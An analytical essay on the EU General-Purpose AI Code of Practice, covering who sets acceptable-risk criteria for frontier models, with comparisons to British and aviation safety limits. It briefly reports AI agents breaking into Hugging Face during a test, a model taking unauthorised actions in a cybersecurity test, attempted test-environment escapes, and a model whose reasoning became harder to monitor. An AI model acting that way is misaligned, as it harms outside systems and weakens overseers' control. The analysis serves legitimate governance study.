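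Under Appendix 2, a model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full process, the provider has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can also serve, without any of these steps. In both cases, the provider must know the model well enough and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, a provider counts as knowing its own models well enough. To use another company's model, it would normally need everything required for a full assessment, including the weights, which rules out most closed models.

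The exception lets older models qualify without a positive finding if they have no known problems. One argument for this is that these models have been in public use for longer than any test before launch. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, were already on the EU market when the Code came out, well over a year ago. They are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a new model that scores no higher is unlikely to be its provider's most dangerous product.

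A safe reference model can still have dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4, which was also on the market before the Code, is one of the models METR's template uses to mark its tier for chemical and biological risk. Its safeguards could make it a safe reference for that risk. A new model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would not qualify, since Appendix 2 excludes known differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

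Small gains in capability could also add up across models, because providers may disregard gains that are minor and harmless. Appendix 2 does not make clear whether a model that took the shorter route can become the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive models that each gain one seemingly harmless point could end up ten points above the original. A careful provider would compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

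If a reference model loses its status, for instance because a serious problem comes to light, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### Anthropic's limited releases

Before the Code existed, some AI companies had promised to halt development under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of company policies, lists commitments to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put suitable safeguards in place. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or paused training, although the reasons they gave had little to do with the Code.

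Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In the system card, a public report on the model's tests and behaviour, Anthropic said it had decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required this decision. The tests in the card relate to that policy and to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic presented as its response to the Californian law SB 53. A company can use the same document to comply with two laws, but Anthropic did not give the Code as its reason for restricting the model.

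The company therefore withheld a model that its own policy would have let it release. This was cautious, but it suggests the policy did not cover what worried its managers. Under the Code, every signatory must have tiers for cyber offence. A provider that restricts a model because of its hacking abilities should be able to name the criterion that led to the decision. If it can't, its criteria probably need revising.

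Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, which checked whether the model behaved as intended. Anthropic later wrote in a risk update that the model was "used heavily" within the company for coding and other work. This kind of internal use also requires a signatory to find that the risks are acceptable, even if the model never goes on sale.

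The date when outside access began is also disputed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that partners had the model before 7 April, and so before Anthropic published the risk discussion that its policy required. The date would also matter under the Code, because a provider must complete the full assessment before placing a model on the market, and supplying it to a few business partners in the EU may already count as doing so.

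On 9 June Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a different model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted partners. In the system card, Anthropic gave the model's "powerful capabilities", rather than the Code, as the reason for the split.

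Both restrictions resemble the usage restrictions and access for vetted users that the Code mentions. But a signatory could not justify such a release by assessing only the version with safeguards. This is because the Code generally treats all versions that contribute to a systemic risk as one model for this purpose, including advanced versions with few safeguards. The signatory would also have to consider what happens if a trusted partner misuses its access or an attacker steals the partner's password.

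According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. If a provider places such a model on the EU market, its Model Report must state whether the government's input informed the decision to proceed.

### Training pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that, after two incidents, it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by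 the UK's AI Security Institute.

Both companies strengthened their controls during the pauses, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In Nolan's account, the companies paused because of the incidents, and neither cited the Code.

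These cases show why the decision to continue training needs better evidence than a few automated tests. The Hugging Face break-in and Mythos 5's unauthorised actions both happened during tests, and the break-in reached computers outside OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Measure 4.2 should make pauses more predictable, since signatories have to write their criteria in advance, but only if the criteria also cover what a model might do during training and testing.

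### The delay and release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several decisions, which some news reports conflated. One was to move the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". No incident prompted the delay, and the company may extend it if it has not made enough progress by January.

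Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, while keeping its existing products on sale. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

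Together, these decisions cover development, marketing and use, the three activities in Measure 4.2. The release pause is closest to what the Code describes, because the company held back its models until it could improve safeguards it had found inadequate. In the training delay, a company acted on a foreseeable risk before there was anything to test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as first steps towards legislation he wants. In explaining them, he did not tie them to the Code, which Anthropic has signed, or cite a finding of unacceptable systemic risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that one of his proposals is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching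 improvements in safety and security. Signatories of the Code have already promised something similar, using thresholds they set themselves.

Anthropic can end a voluntary delay as soon as it is satisfied with its own progress. If it had delayed because it could not find the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 of the Code would require it to add mitigations, reassess the risks and find them acceptable before resuming.

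## The case for letting providers set the criteria

The experts who drafted the Code considered a common risk scale for all signatories and tried out a rule that would have let the AI Office influence what level of risk was unacceptable. Neither idea reached the final text. The chairs and vice-chairs never explained in one place why providers should write the criteria themselves, so a reader has to piece their case together from successive versions of the Code and the accompanying notes.

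### How the rule changed between drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, would have had signatories sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The drafters did not yet know what the tiers should be and asked commenters, "Is there already a nascent standard or a consensus forming?"

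The same draft appeared to give public authorities a larger role. A provider had to set out when its decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", and the drafters gave the AI Office as an example. After feedback, they clarified in the next version that a provider did not need anyone's authorisation and only had to disclose whether external actors were involved in its decisions.

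The drafters came closest to setting a common limit in December 2024, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Every identified risk needed a tier at which the provider would consider the risk unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, signatories would define their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale". Providers would still write and justify their own tiers, but they would also promise to follow any guidance the AI Office had issued, even on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk".

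The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March, no longer included the common scale. The drafters explained that the scale "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways. They could also have resolved the contradiction by removing that flexibility, and they did not say why they removed the scale instead. Providers still had to name an unacceptable tier for each risk on the drafters' main list. Their criteria had to align with best practice endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, or with AI Office guidance where available. The drafters no longer mentioned guidance on the unacceptable level itself.

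The third draft also gave two examples of an unacceptable tier, which the drafters offered to illustrate structure and did not endorse. A model would reach the cyber tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The provider could let a model reach this tier only with security measures that, as the drafters noted, did not exist yet. The loss-of-control tier covered a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data, and the provider had to keep its models from ever reaching it.

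The final Code no longer requires a provider to name an unacceptable tier. The provider only needs at least one tier that its model has not reached. This is a much weaker requirement, since a provider can meet it without saying that any level of risk would be too high. Measure 4.1 does not mention AI Office guidance either, but signatories recognise in a recital that the whole chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with" such guidance, so the Office could still publish its views on acceptable risk.

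| Version | Line the provider had to draw | Outside influence on the line | When the Framework had to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A tier that is intolerable without safeguards | Left open | Updated as necessary before a training run |
| Second draft, December 2024 | An unacceptable tier for every identified risk | Common scale where possible; AI Office guidance where available | Before the final training run |
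| Third draft, March 2025 | An unacceptable tier for each risk on the main list | Endorsed best practice, or AI Office guidance where available | At the latest four weeks after notifying the AI Office |
| Final Code, July 2025 | A tier the model has not reached | None in Measure 4.1; a general recital on AI Office guidance | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before launch |

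The chairs did not explain why they dropped the unacceptable tier. In the statement that the European Commission published with the final text, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect either to this change. Perhaps the label had become misleading, since in all three drafts a provider could go ahead with a model in an "unacceptable" tier if its safeguards were good enough. Industry was also pressing for lighter rules throughout.

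The final text gives providers more freedom to choose their criteria than the drafts did, but less freedom to depart from them. Under the first draft, a provider that had stopped could resume based on a cost-benefit analysis, whereas Measure 4.1 of the final text does not mention benefits. Under the third draft, the comparison with the criteria only had to "inform" the decision to proceed. Now a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable.

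### The lack of an agreed standard

The drafters' question about a nascent standard still had no good answer when they finished. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025, a month before the final Code. It reports on a meeting at which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups as a first step towards a "gold standard". It describes the existing approaches to risk tiers as "divergent and sometimes incompatible", and the underlying science as too immature to show which is best. Even the number of tiers was open, because it depends on how much risk society will tolerate, and nobody had settled how society should decide that.

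A common limit in the Code would therefore have been largely the drafters' own invention. Nine appointed experts would have been deciding, for the whole EU, how likely a catastrophe may be. It is understandable that they did not want to. (A company's managers have no better mandate for that decision, which is one of the main objections to self-assessment.)

The drafters also saw the Code as a temporary "bridge" until a European standard exists. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expected the standards bodies to take up to three years and judged the final Code "an acceptable compromise and first step". Leaving a limit open is less serious in an interim text than in a permanent one, provided that someone returns to it. The chairs asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years,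 and Torchio and Goodger expected the next review by 2027.

The lack of a standard is a better reason to let providers set the criteria for some risks than for others. Caputo and colleagues considered cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical tiers. The field has well-tested methods, a record of past attacks to serve as a baseline, and established incident reporting. Minor AI-enabled attacks will also probably come before major ones, which gives risk managers a chance to correct their estimates. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely, and damage to the information environment may never be quantifiable. The drafters could therefore have let providers set the limit for loss of control and still tried to write a common one for cyber offence.

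The memo also ranks the methods, recommending that risk managers use numerical estimates of harm where they can, build tiers from scenarios where they cannot, and rely on capabilities only where scenarios also fail. Measure 4.1 instead requires every tier to refer to capabilities and makes estimates of risk optional. The third draft was more flexible and would have let a provider define its tiers entirely by expected harm. The drafters may have been swayed by feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. They cited this feedback when they narrowed the rules on forecasting.

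### What providers know

The idea that companies should judge their own safety processes is older than the Code. The UK government's 2023 guide to what good company policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, described AI organisations as "best placed" to decide which processes apply to them.

Providers know things that nobody else knows. They can test unreleased versions of a model with the safeguards removed, they know what went into the training data, and they see how customers use the finished product. Suppose an official wanted to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a particular hacking test. The official would need to know whether the test still distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones, and would probably have to ask the providers.

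A provider's knowledge concerns its model, but acceptability also depends on the world around it. Caputo and colleagues point out that the threat from a model varies with its users' abilities and environment, and suggest that public bodies such as AI safety institutes supply that information. A provider may be the best judge of how much its model would help a criminal group break into a hospital network, but it has no special insight into how many such break-ins the public should tolerate. Caputo and colleagues call the question of who sets the levels "an important political question", which governments are currently leaving to the companies.

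Providers' knowledge is therefore a convincing reason to let them choose the tests and work out which score corresponds to which level of harm, but a much less convincing reason to let them decide how much harm is acceptable.

### Limits that go out of date

The drafters worried that specific rules would become obsolete. One of their stated principles was to balance specific commitments against the flexibility to update quickly as the technology changes. In the second draft they declined to prescribe a fixed set of mitigations because it might become outdated "(or worse, actively counterproductive)". They preferred what they called an outcome-based approach, in which providers commit to safeguards proportionate to the risk.

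The AI Act's compute threshold supports letting providers set the criteria, because its history suggests that fixed numbers can go out of date quickly. Less than a year after the Act came into force, the Code's chairs were already asking the Commission to update the threshold. A fixed test score could go out of date even faster, because a test no longer helps tell models apart once most new ones pass it.

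A limit on harm would go out of date more slowly, though. A rule might, for example, forbid a model from creating more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills 100 people. That rule would mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2025. The tests that providers use to show compliance would have to change, and society might decide to tolerate more or less risk, but faster progress in AI would not make the limit obsolete. So the risk of obsolescence, like the argument from knowledge, is mainly a reason to leave the tests to providers.

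The drafters had another reason to distrust fixed numbers, which is that companies can game them. The second draft contained numerical performance indicators, one of which had larger providers spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. In the third draft they removed this one because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving the indicator's purpose. A common tier would create a similar temptation, since if every provider knew that extra duties began at 60%, some might test less thoroughly and report 58%. However, a provider can do the same with a threshold it sets itself, so the danger of gaming is an argument against relying on a single number, whoever chooses it.

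### Competition between methods

The chairs also hoped that providers would improve on one another's methods. In the principles that opened the third draft, they wanted providers to "compete in and advance" the state of the art in safety governance. Under a similar recital in the final Code, if a provider can show that an alternative method is at least as safe and more efficient, the method should count as an advance that others might adopt.

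Suppose one company defines its risk tier for cyberattacks by how a model performs in hacking exercises, and another by the yearly damage it expects the model to cause. After a few generations of models, real incidents might show which definition gave better warning. If the Code had required every company to use hacking exercises in 2025, nobody could have made that comparison.

Caputo and colleagues agree that the variety of approaches has encouraged experimentation. But they add that it has made it hard to compare companies' practices or to see how much risk the companies create together, and they favour a more standardised approach that still leaves room for innovation. This is a problem for the argument from competition, because methods improve only if someone can tell which one works best, and the drafters made that harder when they gave up the comparable scale.

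The Code does give providers some common ground. All signatories assess the same four specified risks and draw on the same lists of dangerous capabilities and propensities. Campos said he did not think he had ever seen such good taxonomies. The AI Office also receives every signatory's Framework without redactions, so it can compare the criteria even when they use different units. Other providers see much less. CSET noted with regret that signatories publish only summaries of their documents, and only under limited conditions. If companies are to learn from each other's criteria, they will have to do so mostly through the AI Office.

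The strictest method also does not automatically become the norm. A Framework must be at least state of the art, but the drafters explained in the second and third drafts that this did not have to mean "the most detailed, most thorough, or most conservative". If one company sets a cautious cyber tier, the others therefore do not have to match it.

### A justification the regulator can examine

The written justification is the best argument for the chairs' side. Before the Code, according to CSET, acceptable risk thresholds appeared to be "almost universally undefined" across the industry. A company could decide how much risk to impose on everyone else just when it stood to profit from a release. A regulator would have had little to criticise, because the company had made no specific claim.

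Under the Code, the provider has to state its criteria and explain why they ensure that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can then challenge the explanation even if it has no limit of its own. For example, a provider might start its cyber tier at a score of 60% on the claim that weaker models cannot complete an attack on a real company. One documented case of a model that scores 50% completing such an attack would refute that claim.

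Letting providers set the criteria works best when they tie their tiers to actual harm. The third draft required providers to justify in detail how they had chosen their tiers, including how each one related to a harmful outcome. The final wording is less specific, but it is difficult to see how a provider could show that its tiers keep the risk acceptable without describing what would happen if a model exceeded them.

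Some outsiders supported this part of the Code even though they disliked other parts. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, objected to some of the listed risks and to weaker transparency duties overall, but welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it would bring "more process transparency for release decisions". Among providers, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had all voiced support for the Code by the time CSET wrote about it. Because they were supporting the Code as a whole, this is weak evidence of what any of them thinks about this rule.

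Torchio and Goodger object that the full Model Report arrives only at release, when it is harder to intervene. But the provider's criteria are in the Framework, which usually arrives earlier. The AI Office can question them as soon as it receives the Framework, even if it has to wait for the evidence about a particular model.

### Criteria fixed in advance

A provider that writes its own criteria can still bind itself if it does so before it knows whether they will work against its interests. CSET strongly emphasized pre-defined criteria because it thought they would stop providers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

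A company that sets the threshold for its cyber tier at 60% before it builds its next model has little reason to choose a convenient number, because it does not know what the model will score. If the model then scores 62% and a competitor is about to launch, the company will wish it had chosen 65%, but if its earlier commitment holds, it must still put the safeguards in place. It does not matter much who set the threshold, as long as nobody can move it once the score is known.

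Whether the promise holds depends on when the provider must confirm its Framework. Under Measure 1.1, it must do so both within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The two-week deadline looks late enough for a provider to know its test score before it has to commit to a threshold. For a launch on 30 June, the deadline is 16 June, but a normal testing period of 20 business days could have ended on 11 June.

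For most providers, though, the first deadline to arrive is the one four weeks after notification, because they will often know, when planning the training run, that they must notify the Commission. A provider that knows on 4 January must notify within two weeks, by 18 January, and confirm its Framework by 15 February, months before the tests in this example. The deadline two weeks before launch comes first only if the provider notifies the Commission less than six weeks before launch. CSET's argument therefore works quite well for the first version of the Framework.

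The argument is weaker for later versions of a provider's criteria. Under Measure 1.3, a provider may revise its tiers even after it has seen a model's results, as long as it explains the change in a changelog. The drafters still described the acceptance criteria as "pre-defined" in the third draft, but that word does not appear in the corresponding commitment of the final Code.

It is unclear whether the two-week deadline also applies to updates. Measure 1.1 refers to "the Framework", which must explain how the provider will determine that an updated version "is confirmed". This suggests that the version a provider relies on for a launch has to be at least two weeks old. But Measure 1.3 has its own rules for updates, which do not mention a launch. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the Code better, but it would not help much. Even then, the provider in the example could learn on 11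 June that its model had scored 62%, raise the tier from 60% to 65% on 14 June and launch on 30 June. It would have to show the AI Office the new version by 21 June. On the looser reading, it could make the change on 28 June, and the Office might not see it until 5 July, after the launch.

The Code also requires a provider to assess whether its Framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. It must do this at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to doubt the Framework. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them. But a provider that raises the tier to 65% before launch has not breached its Framework, so it would have no breach to record. The change would appear only in the changelog and in the assessment of the Framework's adequacy.

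CSET's claim that providers cannot adjust their tolerance is therefore too strong. A signatory can adjust it, but cannot do so secretly without breaking the Code, and must justify the new criteria in the same way as the old ones. A finding by outside testers that the exercises were easier than real attacks might justify moving from 60% to 65%, but a competitor's imminent launch would not, because it has no bearing on whether the risk is acceptable. A company that loosens its criteria for commercial reasons has to find another justification and defend it to the AI Office, which holds both versions. This should deter some changes, especially at companies that expect the AI Office to read the changelog closely.

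A provider could restore most of what CSET described without amending the Code. Measure 1.1 already requires the provider to describe how it will update its Framework. The provider could state there that the criteria in force when a model's testing begins will apply to that model, and that any later loosening will apply only to the next one.

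## The case for limits set by public authorities

Even a provider that fixes its criteria early and never loosens them is deciding how much risk other people will face. Those people have no say in the decision, and the provider earns money if the model goes on sale. The Dutch civil society organisation ALLAI, in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), wrote that the acceptability of systemic risks "should not be determined by commercial actors". ALLAI sees these as risks to democracy and general safety, from which laws, governments and courts are supposed to protect people.

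*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) called regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define how much risk is too much. Markus Anderljung later helped draft the Code as a vice-chair of the group that left this level to providers. The two positions are partly compatible, because the paper also encouraged companies to start experimenting with their own limits while regulators explored the subject.

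The Code treats the public as a source of information. Samwald and colleagues list lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways a provider might learn how its model affects people, but no Measure gives those people a say in the criteria for acceptable risk.

If each company sets its own limit, two companies can also reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. Suppose each estimates that its new model would add a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 people. One company has set its limit at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The first releases its model, the second holds its model back, and both may have followed the Code. The laxer company's limit then determines the risk to patients whose hospital depends on vulnerable software. The cautious company loses customers without keeping the danger off the market.

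One can think that a public body should decide how much systemic risk is too much without agreeing with ALLAI that all such risk is unacceptable in principle. ALLAI sees only commercial reasons for releasing a model that can ease the development of chemical or biological weapons. But a model that helps scientists find new medicines may also help someone find new toxins, as Koessler and colleagues point out, so a dangerous model can have public value. The AI Act also allows providers to sell models with systemic risk if they assess and mitigate it. Refusing all such risk would amount to banning the most capable models.

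Much of the political criticism of the Code concerned which risks providers must assess. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter about the third draft, objected that the drafters had made measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material voluntary. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act also protested that providers could now choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They cited settled EU case law that only the legislature may set the essential rules on a subject. They did not apply this principle to acceptance criteria, but it is relevant there, since few rules seem more essential than one that sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

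### Setting, judging and seeing

Critics often treat three complaints as one: the provider sets the limit, the provider judges whether its model stays within that limit, and outsiders cannot see the reasoning. Each needs a different remedy. If the AI Office set one cyber risk threshold for all providers, a provider could still test its model badly and report a score below the threshold. Independent testing alone could correct the score, but the provider would still choose the threshold. Publishing the reasoning would let outsiders criticise both the threshold and the test, but would give them no power to change either.

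Martino Lena is mainly concerned with what outsiders can see. She argues that AI companies present value judgments as technical steps. In one example, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused dangerous requests during capability tests. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have helped but declined. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but it is a choice about which error is worse, and the card does not distinguish it from a technical decision.

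How a provider counts refusals can decide whether a model reaches a tier. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25, it scores 40% when refusals count as failures and 65% when they count as successes. Only the second score would reach a tier set at 60%.

The decision in her second example would remain a value judgment however good the science became. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Better measurements might show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone would still have to decide how much deterioration to accept.

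Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life cycle where such judgments arise. Providers would have to classify each decision under it and state the principles behind it. The Office could then see which companies are consistent outliers and challenge them. She does not want the Office to set fixed safety standards, an approach she calls "overly optimistic" given how fast the technology moves.

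A taxonomy would expose the disagreement between the two companies in the cyberattack example, but it would not settle which of them was right. The AI Office would at least know that it still had to form its own view of whether 1 in 1,000 is too high.

### The narrow duty to publish

The Code does little to address the complaint about visibility. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET adds that this duty applies only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and concludes that this significantly reduces public scrutiny.

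The condition is narrow because it concerns only the control of risk. People's interest in knowing what danger a company has accepted on their behalf is not in itself a reason to publish. A provider could also argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the unredacted Framework. The best answer is that publication helps in assessing the risk, because outside experts sometimes find mistakes that a company and its regulator have both missed.

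ALLAI notes that providers may redact these documents or publish only high-level summaries, and doubts how much transparency will result. A company could state in its summary that it uses capability tiers and found the cyber risk acceptable, without disclosing where the relevant tier begins or how large the safety margin was.

There are good reasons to withhold some details. A description of how a filter works could help an attacker get round it, and some test material is dangerous in itself. But knowing the level of risk a provider accepts, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack, does not help anyone carry out an attack.

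### Britain's limits on the risk of death

In Britain, a public body has published such levels for decades. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear plants. He wanted the public, experts and Parliament to have something definite to respond to. In the document that followed, HSE quoted his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

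HSE later set out a general framework in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It divides risks into three zones: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE would normally rule out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits. The boundaries for risks of death are:

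- **Workers:** a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for any but fairly exceptional groups.
- **Members of the public:** the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year when others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society".
- **Everyone:** a yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.
- **Large accidents:** an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

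HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its related guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

The limit for large accidents was based on the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE used that judgment as its reference point, so the limit came from a political decision about an estimated risk rather than from a count of past disasters.

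The operator of a dangerous site still produces the risk analysis. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards and which HSE has since withdrawn, the operator submits a safety report to show that it has taken all necessary measures, and an HSE team decides whether the report shows this. The inspectors also had rough calculation tools for checking whether the operator's analysis was detailed enough for the level of danger.

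HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death for construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit. HSE can also act when a risk is well below the limits. Gas incidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, a risk in the broadly acceptable zone, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

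According to the COMAH guidance, HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where an accident could kill many people although no individual faced a high risk. This is the kind of risk that most resembles systemic risk from AI, so the policy is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the British system.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Most day-to-day decisions follow the principle that companies must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

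This requires more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The COMAH guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefit before they counted as grossly disproportionate. If a measure would probably prevent two deaths over the life of a chemical plant, its benefit would be £3.3 million, and an ordinary comparison would reject it if it cost more than that. With a factor of ten, a plant close to the unacceptable zone might have to spend up to £33 million.

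Companies rarely do this calculation. They usually follow good practice that HSE has recognised after discussions with employers, trade unions and others. If a new technology has no established good practice of its own, they follow existing practice as far as it applies and then consider what more they could do. The COMAH guidance reduces this to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

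The Code has no equivalent of the second question. Once a provider has found a risk acceptable by its own criteria, with a suitable margin, no Measure explicitly requires it to add another safeguard just because doing so would be cheap. The closest provision is a recital under which appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. Public authorities could add a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) without agreeing on a numerical limit. But this duty would work poorly for AI at first, because regulators have had little time to establish what good practice is.

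### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has a much stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It gives a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

Aviation regulators based their limit for each failure condition on the accident record. According to the *Advisory Material Joint*, a European guidance text, historical evidence suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. The training company Sassofia (2024) attributes about 10% of these accidents to system failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed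 a hundredth of the rate for system failures.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The starting point is an observed accident rate, but the figure of 100 failure conditions is an assumed round number. No manufacturer can test directly whether an aircraft meets the resulting limit, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers instead calculate the failure rate from how often parts fail and how those failures combine, and regulators review the analysis before they certify the aircraft.

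Like the Code, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is voluntary. It describes one way to comply with the aircraft safety rules, and the FAA will consider others. The difference is that in aviation the public authority writes both the guidance and the underlying criteria. A manufacturer that proposes another way to show that its aircraft is safe enough must still meet those criteria.

For some cabin safety equipment, the FAA accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead of probability estimates. Emergency evacuations depend on so many factors that it considers the probabilities impossible to determine. It also issues "special conditions", which are rules for a particular aircraft with a novel or unusual design. An AI regulator could use both methods. For example, it could require certain safeguards for any model that can carry out a cyberattack alone, without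 estimating how likely such an attack is.

Aviation also shows how slowly public criteria can change. In May 2010, a working group recommended consistent rules for hidden failures in aircraft systems. The European regulator adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed with *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA acted partly because its existing standards had been inadequate to prevent some accidents.

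| | Who sets the limit | Who produces the numbers | Who judges the result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major industrial sites in Britain | HSE, drawing on ministers' decisions | The operator | HSE inspectors | Risk estimates for existing sites, accident statistics |
| Large passenger aircraft | Aviation regulators | The manufacturer | Aviation regulators | Accident record, failure rates of parts |
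| AI models under the Code | The provider | The provider, often with outside evaluators | The provider, subject to the AI Office's review | Model tests, expert judgment, a short record of incidents |

In all three cases the company does most of the analysis, so self-assessment is not unusual. The Code differs in that the company also chooses the limit and is the first to judge whether its model meets it.

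### A common unacceptable tier

The smallest change would be to restore the tier that the drafters removed and make it the same for all signatories. A revised Code could, for instance, define a level of hacking ability at which every signatory must stop unless it has certain safeguards. A cautious provider would then no longer lose customers to another signatory with a laxer tier.

One objection comes from ALLAI, which welcomed the removal of the "unacceptable" tier. In its view, the drafts had set the threshold for intervention too high and would have let potentially dangerous models advance before anyone acted. A common tier could have the same effect if providers treated everything below it as permitted. British regulators avoid this problem by also requiring companies to reduce risks within the limit until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A common tier for AI would need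 a similar duty.

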